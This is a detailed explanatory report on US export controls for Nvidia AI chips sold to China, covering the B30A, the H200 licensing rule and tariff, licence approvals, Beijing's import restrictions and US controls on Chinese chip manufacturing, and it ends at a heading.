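Nvidia also wanted to sell the B30A, a much more powerful chip that would have needed a licence. It belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which succeeded that of the H100 and H20. The top Blackwell chip, the B300, has two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM. The B30A would reportedly have one die and four stacks, and therefore about half the B300's performance.

IFP estimated that the B30A, which is half a B300, would have a TPP of 30,000, almost twice that of the H100 and more than 12 times that of the H20. This is more than 18 times the 1,600 at which BIS begins to control chips with its performance density. Its expected memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s was the same as the H20's and far above the April limit. The two chips would therefore have been about equally fast at serving a few users, but the B30A would have been far better at training and at serving many users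 at once. IFP cited a price of about $22,500 for the B30A, roughly twice the H20's.

President Trump said on 11 August 2025 that he might allow a Blackwell chip with "30% to 50%" taken off. IFP calculated that such a chip would have 12 to 17 times the H20's computing power. Buyers could also make up for weaker chips by using more of them. IFP estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s.

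IFP opposed the sale, and its main estimates were those most favourable to its case. It estimated that the United States would acquire 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if the government banned all AI chip exports to China, but less than four times as much if it approved the B30A. For the first estimate, IFP assumed that nobody would smuggle chips into China. With smuggling at roughly the 2024 rate, the advantage under a ban fell to between 11 and 12 times. Approval would still have cut that advantage by about two-thirds, provided that Chinese companies bought more than a fifth of Nvidia's output, as IFP assumed in its most cautious scenario. Beijing's ban on weaker Nvidia chips made purchases on that scale uncertain, although IFP expected the ban to be short-lived because Chinese factories could not meet demand.

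Supporters of selling the B30A argued that it would take customers from Huawei and so slow the growth of China's chip industry. IFP replied that Huawei's sales depended on how many chips it could make, not on demand, and that Beijing could always reserve part of the market for Huawei. The B30A would probably have won back more of the market for Nvidia than any chip since the H800, but the US government did not clear it. In October 2025 a White House adviser said the administration planned to approve only less advanced chips such as the H20. Two months later, Trump chose the H200, which is faster than the H20 but a generation older than the B30A.

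## Licensed sales of the H200 from December 2025

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced in a social media post quoted by ArcaMax that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and that the United States would receive 25%. The announcement followed a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping. Huang had also lobbied for months before the government eased its policy, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

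Exporting the H200 to China still requires a licence. Under a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications case by case. Since 2022, it had presumed refusal for chips this powerful.

### The two limits

A chip qualifies for the easier review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The bandwidth figure is the total for all the memory a chip uses, whether HBM or cheaper graphics memory, so a designer can't stay under the limit by splitting traffic between the two. The exporter must also report the chip's interconnect bandwidth, but BIS set no limit on it.

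These are approximate figures for the H200 and three other chips:

| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth (limit 6,500 GB/s) | Review for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s | case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | case by case |
| Nvidia B30A (planned) | 30,000 | 4,000 GB/s | presumption of denial |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | presumption of denial |

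The B200, a leading chip of the Blackwell generation, is about 70% over the speed limit and 23% over the memory limit. The B30A would have met the memory limit but not the speed limit. BIS seems to have set the speed limit to fit AMD's chip, which is less than 1% below it, while the H200 is 25% below it.

Nvidia can't use that margin to build a faster chip for China. According to the rule's summary, the easier review covers only chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The new policy therefore gives Nvidia no reason to design another China-specific chip like the A800 or H20.

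### The H200 and the H20

The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. It compares with the H20 as follows:

| Property | H20 | H200 | H200 relative to H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 148 trillion | 989 trillion | 6.7 times |
| 64-bit operations per second | 1 trillion | 34 trillion | 34 times |
| Memory | 96 GB | 141 GB | 1.5 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,000 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s | 1.2 times |
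| Links between chips | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | the same |
| Power | 400 W | 700 W | 1.75 times |

The H200 is only slightly faster than the H20 for a chatbot with few users. It reads the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model, stored at one byte each, in 14.6 milliseconds, compared with 17.5 on the H20. When 200 users share each pass, the H20 needs about 95 milliseconds for the arithmetic, while the H200 still finishes the pass in about 15.

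The gap is just as large in training. The H200 matches the arithmetic speed of the H800s that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, and it keeps the 64-bit speed that Nvidia had removed from the H800 and H20.

The US government agreed to allow sales of the H200 eight months after stopping sales of the H20 over its memory bandwidth. The H200 has more memory bandwidth than the H20 and nearly seven times its arithmetic speed.

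### The conditions

To get the easier review, an exporter has to certify that the sale meets a list of conditions and provide supporting data, or commit to doing both before shipping. Otherwise, BIS applies a presumption of denial, as before.

Two of the conditions protect American buyers. The exports must not delay any American customer's order for the H200 or any other advanced chip the exporter sells. The exporter also must not use factory capacity that would otherwise go to similar or better chips for users in the United States. The second condition could be hard to meet, because TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's Blackwell chips on closely related production processes, so making new H200s for China could mean making fewer Blackwell chips for Americans. Nvidia could meet the condition much more easily by selling H200s it already had in stock.

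Another condition caps shipments to China and Macau at 50% of the product's shipments to American customers. The rule's introduction expresses the cap in units and the regulation itself uses TPP, but the result is the same for a single model. American shipments include those from the product's launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had delivered 1 million H200s to American customers by then, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. A chip made only for China would have an allowance of zero. The H200's allowance grows only while American customers keep buying the chip, so it will level off as they move to newer ones.

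Before export, an independent laboratory must test each shipment in the United States, though it may test only a sample of the chips. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale. It checks that the chip's speed, memory and interconnect bandwidth do not exceed the figures in the application.

The remaining conditions concern who uses the chips. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence users, weapons programmes or companies on the Entity List. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and customer screening procedures. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must list any intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. A cloud customer needs BIS's agreement to share the parameters of a model trained on the chips with a user not named in the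 application.

Much of this information comes from the Chinese buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it would routinely check the certifications, but it can verify an exporter's shipping records far more easily than it can find out who is using a data centre in China.

### The 25% tariff

The 15% payment on H20 sales had been open to challenge as an export tax or a licence fee. For the H200, the government collects its 25% as an import tariff, which Trump imposed by proclamation on 14 January 2026. Nvidia brings the chips from Taiwan into the United States and pays the tariff before they go on to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips take this route so that the government can collect the money.

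In practice, the January rule requires Nvidia to ship H200s to China through the United States. The easier review covers only exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes it will deny licenses for chips sent to China directly from Taiwan or any other country. The testing must also take place in the United States.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China. Tencent, for example, has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

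An import tariff is easier to defend in court than a payment for an export licence, since the Constitution allows taxes on imports but not exports. A challenger could still argue that a tariff on chips that enter the country only to leave again is in effect an export tax. The tariff owed depends on the value declared at the border, which may be lower than the price the Chinese customer pays.

### Licences and sales so far

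The most detailed account of the licences comes from government records that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published on 19 November 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) shows that BIS approved more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips requested, or about a quarter. Some applications for the rest may have been pending rather than refused.

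These totals cover AMD as well as Nvidia. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) dates the approvals to the six months from December 2025 to May 2026 and gives figures for four buyers: 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four buyers account for less than a third of the total. Reuters had earlier reported that ten Chinese companies, including ByteDance, were approved to buy the H200.

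The approvals were large compared with earlier sales. If all 879,000 chips were H200s, their combined arithmetic speed would equal that of about 5.9 million H20s, almost six times as many as Nvidia probably sold in China in 2024. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia cards in China in the first half of 2026, which gave the company its 34% share. If Nvidia had delivered another 879,000 and its rivals' sales had stayed the same, its share would have been about 54%. This estimate is too high, because some of the approved chips were AMD's and some would have replaced other purchases, but it suggests that US licensing was no longer the main limit on Nvidia's share in early 2026.

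BIS may have approved the sales under pressure. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pushed staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

Mast's committee objected that BIS had approved sales to Alibaba and Tencent, which the US defence department lists as Chinese military companies. These approvals did not necessarily break the January rule, because BIS uses its own definition of a military user and the defence department's list does not by itself block an export licence. More seriously, the committee alleged that Nvidia had asked to rely on possible smuggling fronts for some sales.

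Few of the approved chips reached China at first. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries in August, after Beijing began to approve some imports.

Nvidia's sales in China recovered briefly. The company reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in the quarter to 25 October, though its August forecast had included no such revenue. The Hopper generation includes both the H200 and the H20, and Nvidia did not report them separately. The sales were about half of what the H20 alone had brought in during the quarter to April 2025, and about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data centre revenue for the October quarter. A 25% tariff on their full value would have raised $600 million, compared with the roughly $9 million due under the 15% arrangement.

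The recovery may already be over. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned in November 2026, told investors on 17 November that Nvidia was "no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". The company again left these sales out of its forecast, as *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) also reported. Kress did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

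Technopolis News concluded that Nvidia would rather lose the sales than keep testing the US government's patience. That is possible, since Nvidia announced a new board committee on export controls and national security the same day. But Beijing was still restricting H200 imports, so the company may instead have had few customers who could take delivery.

BIS had released a new rule on remote computing two days before Kress spoke. It requires a licence for chips used in foreign data centres that provide Chinese companies with a combined TPP of more than 12 million, equal to about 760 H200s. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. The rule does not appear to have changed the H200 policy, since none of the main changes Morrison Foerster listed concerned the January limits or conditions.

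### The case for the sales and the objections in Congress

BIS justified the January rule on the grounds of American leadership in AI, and said the conditions would stop China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. This explains the conditions, but not how selling the H200 to China helps the United States lead. Huang tried to make that case. He said on a podcast in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", and he had long argued that the controls helped Chinese chipmakers.

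The main objection is that the H200 would give China the computing power it lacks. At a hearing in January 2026, Mast said China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell its chips there freely. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that the expert witnesses did not think China was about to take the lead, but also warned that more American chips would strengthen its AI industry and armed forces. In April, after a classified briefing, Mast and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee (2026) said the controls had increased America's advantage and called on Congress to close the remaining loopholes.

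Mast was describing unrestricted sales, which the January rule does not allow. The 50% cap also leaves American buyers with at least twice as many H200s as Chinese buyers, as well as all the Blackwell chips. However, BIS approved enough chips in six months to make a difference to China. If they were all H200s, their combined arithmetic speed would exceed that of all the accelerators Huawei shipped in 2025, even if those were all 910Cs.

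Several bills would limit the government's freedom to approve such sales:

- **The SAFE Chips Act**, introduced in early December 2025, would make BIS refuse licences for chips above the existing limits for 30 months.
- **The AI OVERWATCH Act**, which Mast introduced on 19 December 2025, would require the government to notify Congress before it allows sales of powerful AI chips to China and other adversaries, much as it does for arms sales.
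- **The Chip Security Act** would add safeguards against the diversion of exported chips.

Accounts differ on whether the AI OVERWATCH Act would cover the H20. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the draft applied to any chip at least as capable as the H20. Tom's Hardware later wrote that the bill would let Nvidia sell the H20 without a licence to buyers that the government had not blacklisted. Under both accounts, the H200 would be subject to congressional review.

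The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026, according to Roll Call (2026). David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, opposed it and endorsed a post saying that the bill would weaken the president's position against China. The committee has also approved the Chip Security Act.

In December 2026, the January committee vote was still the latest reported step for the AI OVERWATCH Act. To become law, the bill must pass both the House and the Senate, and then either the president must sign it or Congress must override his veto. If it has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

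## China's own limits on buying Nvidia chips

In early November 2026, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports into mainland China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). For comparison, IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia cards of all kinds in the first half of the year. By November, Chinese authorities had been discouraging or blocking purchases of Nvidia chips for more than two years.

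Chinese authorities have published few of their limits on buying Nvidia chips. A regulator can instead call in a company's managers and tell them what it expects, a practice known as window guidance. The company usually complies because it depends on the same regulators for permits, and there is no public order for it to challenge. The public learns of the guidance when people at the companies talk to reporters anonymously. Their accounts may be accurate, but they may not know who else received the same message.

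### Guidance to buy Chinese chips

The first measures favoured Chinese chips without forbidding Nvidia's. In April 2024 Beijing's city government published a plan to subsidise companies that bought domestic AI chips, aiming to make the city's computing infrastructure self-reliant by 2027. Shanghai's plan for 2024 and 2025 called for more than half the chips in the city's new AI computing centres to be Chinese. Such plans matter most to projects that depend on public money, because a private company that pays for its own data centre can forgo the subsidy.

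Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese regulators had also begun to discourage companies from buying the H20. This was advice rather than a ban, and it had little visible effect, since H20 sales kept growing into early 2025.

In March 2025 the Financial Times reported that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, was encouraging data centres to use chips that met an energy-efficiency standard, which the H20 did not meet. Officials had not enforced the standard strictly, and Nvidia kept selling large numbers of H20s until the US licence requirement stopped the sales in April.

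### The campaign against the H20

China's internet and data security regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the company announced that Washington would let it sell the H20 again. The CAC announced that it had asked Nvidia to submit documents and explain the risk of "backdoors" in the H20, meaning hidden features that would let an outsider control a chip or read its data.

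The CAC pointed out that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It gave no technical evidence that the H20 contained such technology. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer argued publicly that such features would help hackers.

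The summons gave cautious buyers a good reason to avoid the H20, though it did not ban purchases. In August, Bloomberg reported that authorities had sent notices to a range of companies advising them against the chip, most strongly for government or national security work. Reuters reported that officials had also asked large internet companies, including Tencent and ByteDance, why they needed the H20 when they could buy Chinese chips. The Financial Times named the CAC, the NDRC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) as the agencies behind the campaign.

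The advice therefore reached private companies as well as state bodies, and this time it seems to have worked. Nvidia sold very few H20s under its new licences, although Chinese companies had been ordering large numbers of them before the US restriction.

### The RTX Pro 6000D and the customs checks

In September 2025 the CAC told ByteDance, Alibaba and other large technology companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to the Financial Times. Nvidia had designed the card so that it would not need a US licence. The newspaper reported that some of the companies had planned to buy tens of thousands, though a few days earlier Reuters had found little interest in the card among major buyers. Huang said publicly that he was disappointed, which supports the report that Beijing had stepped in.

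The reported order went further than the August advice because officials told companies to stop buying rather than to justify their purchases, and because the product had no known security problem. According to the Financial Times, regulators had first asked Chinese chipmakers how their products compared with Nvidia's, and had concluded that the best Chinese chips matched those Nvidia could still sell in China. This was plausible for the RTX Pro 6000D, which was much weaker than the H20.

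In the same week, another regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's antimonopoly law. It said Nvidia had violated the conditions the regulator set when approving the company's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. The finding gave Beijing another way to put pressure on Nvidia, though it didn't restrict chip purchases.

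In October the Financial Times reported that customs officers had begun strict checks on chip shipments at major ports. Officers first looked for the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, to make sure that companies followed the regulators' guidance, and later extended the checks to all advanced chips, including those smuggled in breach of US rules. The checks apply to every importer, including small resellers that regulators would be unlikely to summon, but they don't cover chips already in the country. IDC's figures imply about 1 million Nvidia cards in China in the second half of 2025, so either the checks missed a lot or many of those cards were types that officers allowed in.

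### Data centres with state money

Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had issued guidance requiring new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. If a project was less than 30% complete, its operator had to remove any foreign chips installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. Reuters' sources did not know whether the guidance applied nationwide or only in some provinces.

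This worked as a procurement rule for projects that the state helped pay for. It covered every foreign AI chip, including the H20 and any more powerful Nvidia chip that Washington might later allow. It could affect many buyers, because state support for data centres is common in China. Reuters found that AI data centre projects had received more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021. The rule would not have covered a data centre that ByteDance built entirely with its own money.

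The authorities also made Chinese chips cheaper to run. The Financial Times reported that local governments in provinces such as Gansu and Guizhou were offering large data centres discounts of up to half on their power bills if they used domestic chips. Chinese chips generally need more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, so the discount offsets one of their main disadvantages.

The main measures up to the summer of 2026, including those against the H200, were as follows:

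| Date | Body | Measure | Buyers it reached | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Beijing city government | Subsidies for buying Chinese AI chips | Companies in the city | Published |
| September 2024 | Regulators | Advice to avoid the H20 | Technology companies | Unnamed sources |
| July 2025 | CAC | Summons of Nvidia over the H20 | None directly | Published |
| August 2025 | CAC, NDRC and MIIT | Advice against ordering the H20 | Internet companies and state bodies | Unnamed sources |
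| September 2025 | CAC | Order to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D | Large technology companies | Unnamed sources |
| October 2025 | Customs | Checks at major ports | All importers | Unnamed sources |
| November 2025 | Not identified | Chinese chips only in state-funded data centres | Projects with state money | Unnamed sources |
| January 2026 | Customs | Refusal to admit the H200 | All importers | Unnamed sources |
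| July 2026 | NDRC | Approval of individual H200 purchases | Selected AI companies | Unnamed sources |

None of the measures in the table that forbid buying Nvidia chips has been published. They are known only from unnamed sources, and details such as the 30% threshold could be wrong or incomplete. But the reports are consistent with one another, and Nvidia's accounts and US officials' statements both confirm that hardly any licensed chips reached China until the summer of 2026.

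### The H200, first blocked and then rationed

President Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200 gave Beijing a harder choice, because no Chinese chipmaker had a clear equivalent. In January 2026, Reuters reported that customs officials had told agents the H200 could not enter the country, and the government had told technology companies not to buy it unless necessary. At the end of the month, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

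No significant deliveries followed. In May, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the H200 had not yet earned any revenue in China, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). She was "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country".

Beijing began to relent in July, when officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some H200s if they said how many they needed and why. The total might be below 200,000 chips, which would be less than a quarter of the 879,000 that BIS had approved for Chinese buyers. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that it would also be less than half of what Chinese companies had asked for. The Straits Times noted that a single large data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

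The change took some weeks to have an effect. In mid-July, US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Each purchase needed the NDRC's approval, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware).

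Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that Washington had cleared the companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, but that Beijing wanted them to keep the hardware outside the mainland. The 100,000 figure is rounded or partial, at least for Tencent, since US government records show that it was approved for 150,000 chips. Based on the reported numbers, each company had brought in about a tenth of its allowance.

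Chinese regulators told the companies that they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, which is part of China but has its own customs border. The two governments' rules left few other places to put them, because BIS applies a presumption of denial to licences for Chinese companies' data centres abroad. But Hong Kong doesn't have enough electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware. At 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s would need 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment.

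By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each. If each chip sold for $25,000, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October would amount to about 96,000 chips, although those sales also include any H20s. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $15 billion at that price, so Nvidia had probably not yet booked most of them as sales.

Chinese buyers wanted Nvidia's chips. AsiaOne quoted a person who said that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market by the end of October, about three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also turned to a weaker product that complies with the US export rules, ordering more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards with a total list price of over $35 billion.

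Those orders exceed the 2.2 million Nvidia cards that IDC counted in China in all of 2025. If Beijing lets the cards in, Nvidia's share of units could rise sharply, even though each card is much less powerful than an H200. But orders do not guarantee deliveries, as the RTX Pro 6000D showed a year earlier.

Nvidia halted licensed shipments in November, which left the fate of the H200s in Hong Kong uncertain and, Reuters reported, raised doubts about the future of the licensing agreement between Washington and Beijing. Even if Nvidia resumes shipping, the chips will need Chinese approval to enter the mainland in large numbers.

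### Beijing's motives

The Chinese government has not published a full explanation of these limits. When reporters asked about the H200 in July 2026, a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington said that China favoured cooperation and opposed the "weaponisation" of technological and economic issues. He did not explain why China was restricting imports.

Some reports present the limits as a reaction to American behaviour. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said on television that Washington wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, but was not offering even its third-best products. The Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders found these remarks insulting and that regulators stepped up their campaign against the H20 in response. The remarks may explain the campaign's timing and intensity, but Bloomberg had reported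 similar guidance ten months earlier, and Beijing was still limiting imports more than a year later.

China's concern about depending on Nvidia is a better reason to connect its limits with US policy. Washington had stopped sales of the A100, the A800 and the H20 with little or no notice, so a Chinese company that built its business on Nvidia chips could lose its supply at any time. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a research academy under China's commerce ministry, said of US restrictions in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) that the United States "eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses". Global Times is a state newspaper, and its article blames US policy for the shift to Chinese chips without mentioning Beijing's import limits. But Huo's description is fair for the H20, which Nvidia could sell freely, then not at all, and then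 only under licence, within five months.

There is less evidence that security was the main concern. The CAC had some reason to worry about tracking, since the Chip Security Act, then before Congress, would have required exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. The strongest advice against the H20 went to government bodies, which also makes sense if officials feared spying. But the CAC had a record of using security reviews against American chipmakers. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from Micron, a US maker of memory chips, without publishing the technical findings. And in 2026, Beijing let leading Chinese AI companies train models on the H200, which would be odd if it believed the United States could spy on Nvidia chips or switch them off.

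China wanted to replace foreign chips long before the US controls on AI accelerators. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for developing the chip industry in 2014, and a national investment fund followed the same year. *Made in China 2025*, an industrial plan the State Council published in 2015, set a target of making 40% of core components and key materials at home by 2020 and 70% by 2025. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that China had ordered government offices to replace foreign computers and software within three years.

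The 2019 order came a few months after Washington restricted sales to Huawei, so it may have been partly a response to US policy. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) also attributes Chinese chipmakers' rush towards self-sufficiency to those restrictions. The 2014 guidelines and the 2015 targets came before the restrictions, so they can't have been a response to them.

However, these older policies did not stop private companies from buying Nvidia accelerators. Nvidia's business in China was worth billions of dollars a year before the US controls, and Beijing showed little sign of objecting. The policies explain why the government wanted Chinese chips, but not why it waited until 2024 to discourage purchases of Nvidia's. By then, US controls had made Nvidia a less reliable supplier and weakened the chips it could sell in China, and Chinese chips had improved enough to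 replace some of Nvidia's.

How Beijing rationed the H200 is the best evidence of its priorities. According to AsiaOne, officials wanted companies to use the H200 for training and to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. Chinese chips can already do much of the inference work, whereas training a leading model requires thousands of chips to work together reliably for months. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. Beijing would have had little reason to treat training and inference differently if it were simply retaliating or thought the chips unsafe.

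Inference is also where Chinese chipmakers have the most to gain from a protected market. Chen Jing, of China's Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told Global Times that Nvidia's long-term risk is that developers will adapt their software to Chinese hardware. Once their models run reliably on other chips, Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, will no longer tie them to the company. By reserving inference for Chinese chips, Beijing gives developers a reason to adapt their software now, even if they would rather buy from Nvidia.

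The timing of China's limits is weak evidence of how much US policy mattered. Beijing stepped up its campaign against the H20 just after Washington agreed to license it, and blocked the H200 just after Trump approved it. Either defiance or a wish to protect Chinese chipmakers could explain this timing, because Beijing has no need to block chips that Washington won't let Nvidia sell. The loosening in July 2026 is better evidence, because US policy on the H200 had not changed since January. Chinese AI companies were struggling to find enough computing power, and The Straits Times reported that this demand had helped to change officials' minds. How long Beijing can keep Nvidia out therefore depends heavily on how many good chips China can make itself.

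## US limits on China's ability to make rival chips

US controls also limit how many accelerators Chinese companies can make. This supports Nvidia's market share, because a company that can't get enough of Huawei's Ascend accelerators has more reason to buy Nvidia's.

An accelerator goes through several factories. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, prints the processor's circuits on silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into dies. A memory company makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packaging company joins dies and memory into a finished chip. The main US measures affect these steps:

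| Date | Measure | Production step it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| May and August 2020 | Licence requirement for foreign foundries that supply Huawei | Making processor dies abroad |
| October 2022 and October 2023 | Licence requirement for advanced chipmaking equipment | Making processor and memory dies in China |
| December 2024 | Licence requirement for HBM, and wider equipment controls | Buying memory abroad, and making it in China |
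| January 2025 | Checks on foundries' customers | Making processor dies abroad through another company |
| May 2025 | Warning about Ascend chips | None, since it concerns the sale and use of finished chips |

### Foundries outside China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but the Taiwanese foundry TSMC could still make many of its chips. A May 2020 rule required a licence when a foreign plant used certain US technology or equipment to make chips that Huawei had designed. Huawei could still buy chips designed by others until August, when BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) extended the requirement to any chip made with that technology or equipment and meant for Huawei or its products. Foundries had until 14 September 2020 to deliver chips already in production. BIS refused to exempt older types of chip.

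Huawei turned to SMIC, China's leading foundry, but it also regained access to TSMC. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., SemiAnalysis, 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of the controls. The research group Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through an intermediary in 2024. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best accelerator of 2025, found TSMC dies.

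The January 2025 rule was meant to close this route, though it could not recover the dies Huawei already had. The rule requires foundries to presume that any chip they make on an advanced process is a restricted AI accelerator, unless a trusted designer or packaging company vouches for it, for instance by confirming that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Foundries can no longer simply accept a customer's description of its chip.

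### Equipment for Chinese factories

The October 2022 rule required a licence for machines used to make advanced chips in China. Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese plants make such chips, even if the machines came from other countries. For processors, the limit was roughly the 14-nanometre generation, which is older than the 7-nanometre class SMIC uses for the Ascend. A separate limit covered DRAM, the memory that manufacturers stack to make HBM. In October 2023, BIS added more types of machine to the controls.

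Chinese companies kept buying equipment made outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) therefore extended the controls to certain foreign machines that contain even one chip made with US tools. The bureau presumes that every chip is made with such tools. The rule largely exempts countries that can impose their own controls. Patel and colleagues see this exemption as a serious weakness, because Japan and the Netherlands often follow new US controls months later or not at all, and Chinese factories stock up in the meantime.

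The controls have made SMIC's production of 7-nanometre chips slower and more wasteful, but have not stopped it. Without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC.

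A high defect rate reduces the yield of large dies most, because one defect can ruin a whole die. Epoch AI gives an example that assumes 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect rate, only about 18% of the 910C's dies, at 665 square millimetres each, would work. Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 950, has dies of about 400 square millimetres, of which 35% would work, so a wafer would yield more than three times as many good dies as it would for the 910C. The 70% figure is not a measurement of SMIC's process, but the example explains why Huawei shrank the die.

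### Memory

BIS announced the HBM control on 2 December 2024, but suppliers did not have to comply until 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China that month, according to Patel and colleagues, who put China's total stock from all suppliers at 13 million. Huawei's 910C uses eight stacks, so the total stock was enough for about 1.6 million of them, and the control did little to limit Huawei at first. The control also exempts certain shipments involving American or allied companies' operations in restricted countries, according to the law firm Thompson Hine.

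China's main hope for replacing this stock is the memory maker CXMT. In October 2025 DIGITIMES reported that CXMT had sent Huawei samples of HBM3, the generation used in the H100, and would begin mass production in 2026. But Mujtaba's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported a delay to the second half of 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* put CXMT more than two generations behind the leading foreign manufacturers and blamed the equipment controls.

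The shortage had not ended by November 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *HBM smuggling*, citing The Information, that Chinese manufacturers couldn't make enough HBM and that Huawei had asked some customers to find their own.

### The warning about Ascend chips

In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using the Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D could break US export rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with US technology without the necessary licence. It first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" was a violation, then softened the wording.

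The warning could deter foreign buyers, who have more to fear from US penalties than most Chinese buyers do. Patel and colleagues describe Malaysia quickly distancing itself from an Ascend project. The warning had no visible effect in China, since IDC's figures imply that Huawei shipped more cards in the second half of 2025 than in the first. If the warning reduced exports, it left more Ascends for Chinese buyers, which would slightly lower Nvidia's share in China.

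### Kessler's 200,000 chips and IDC's 812,000

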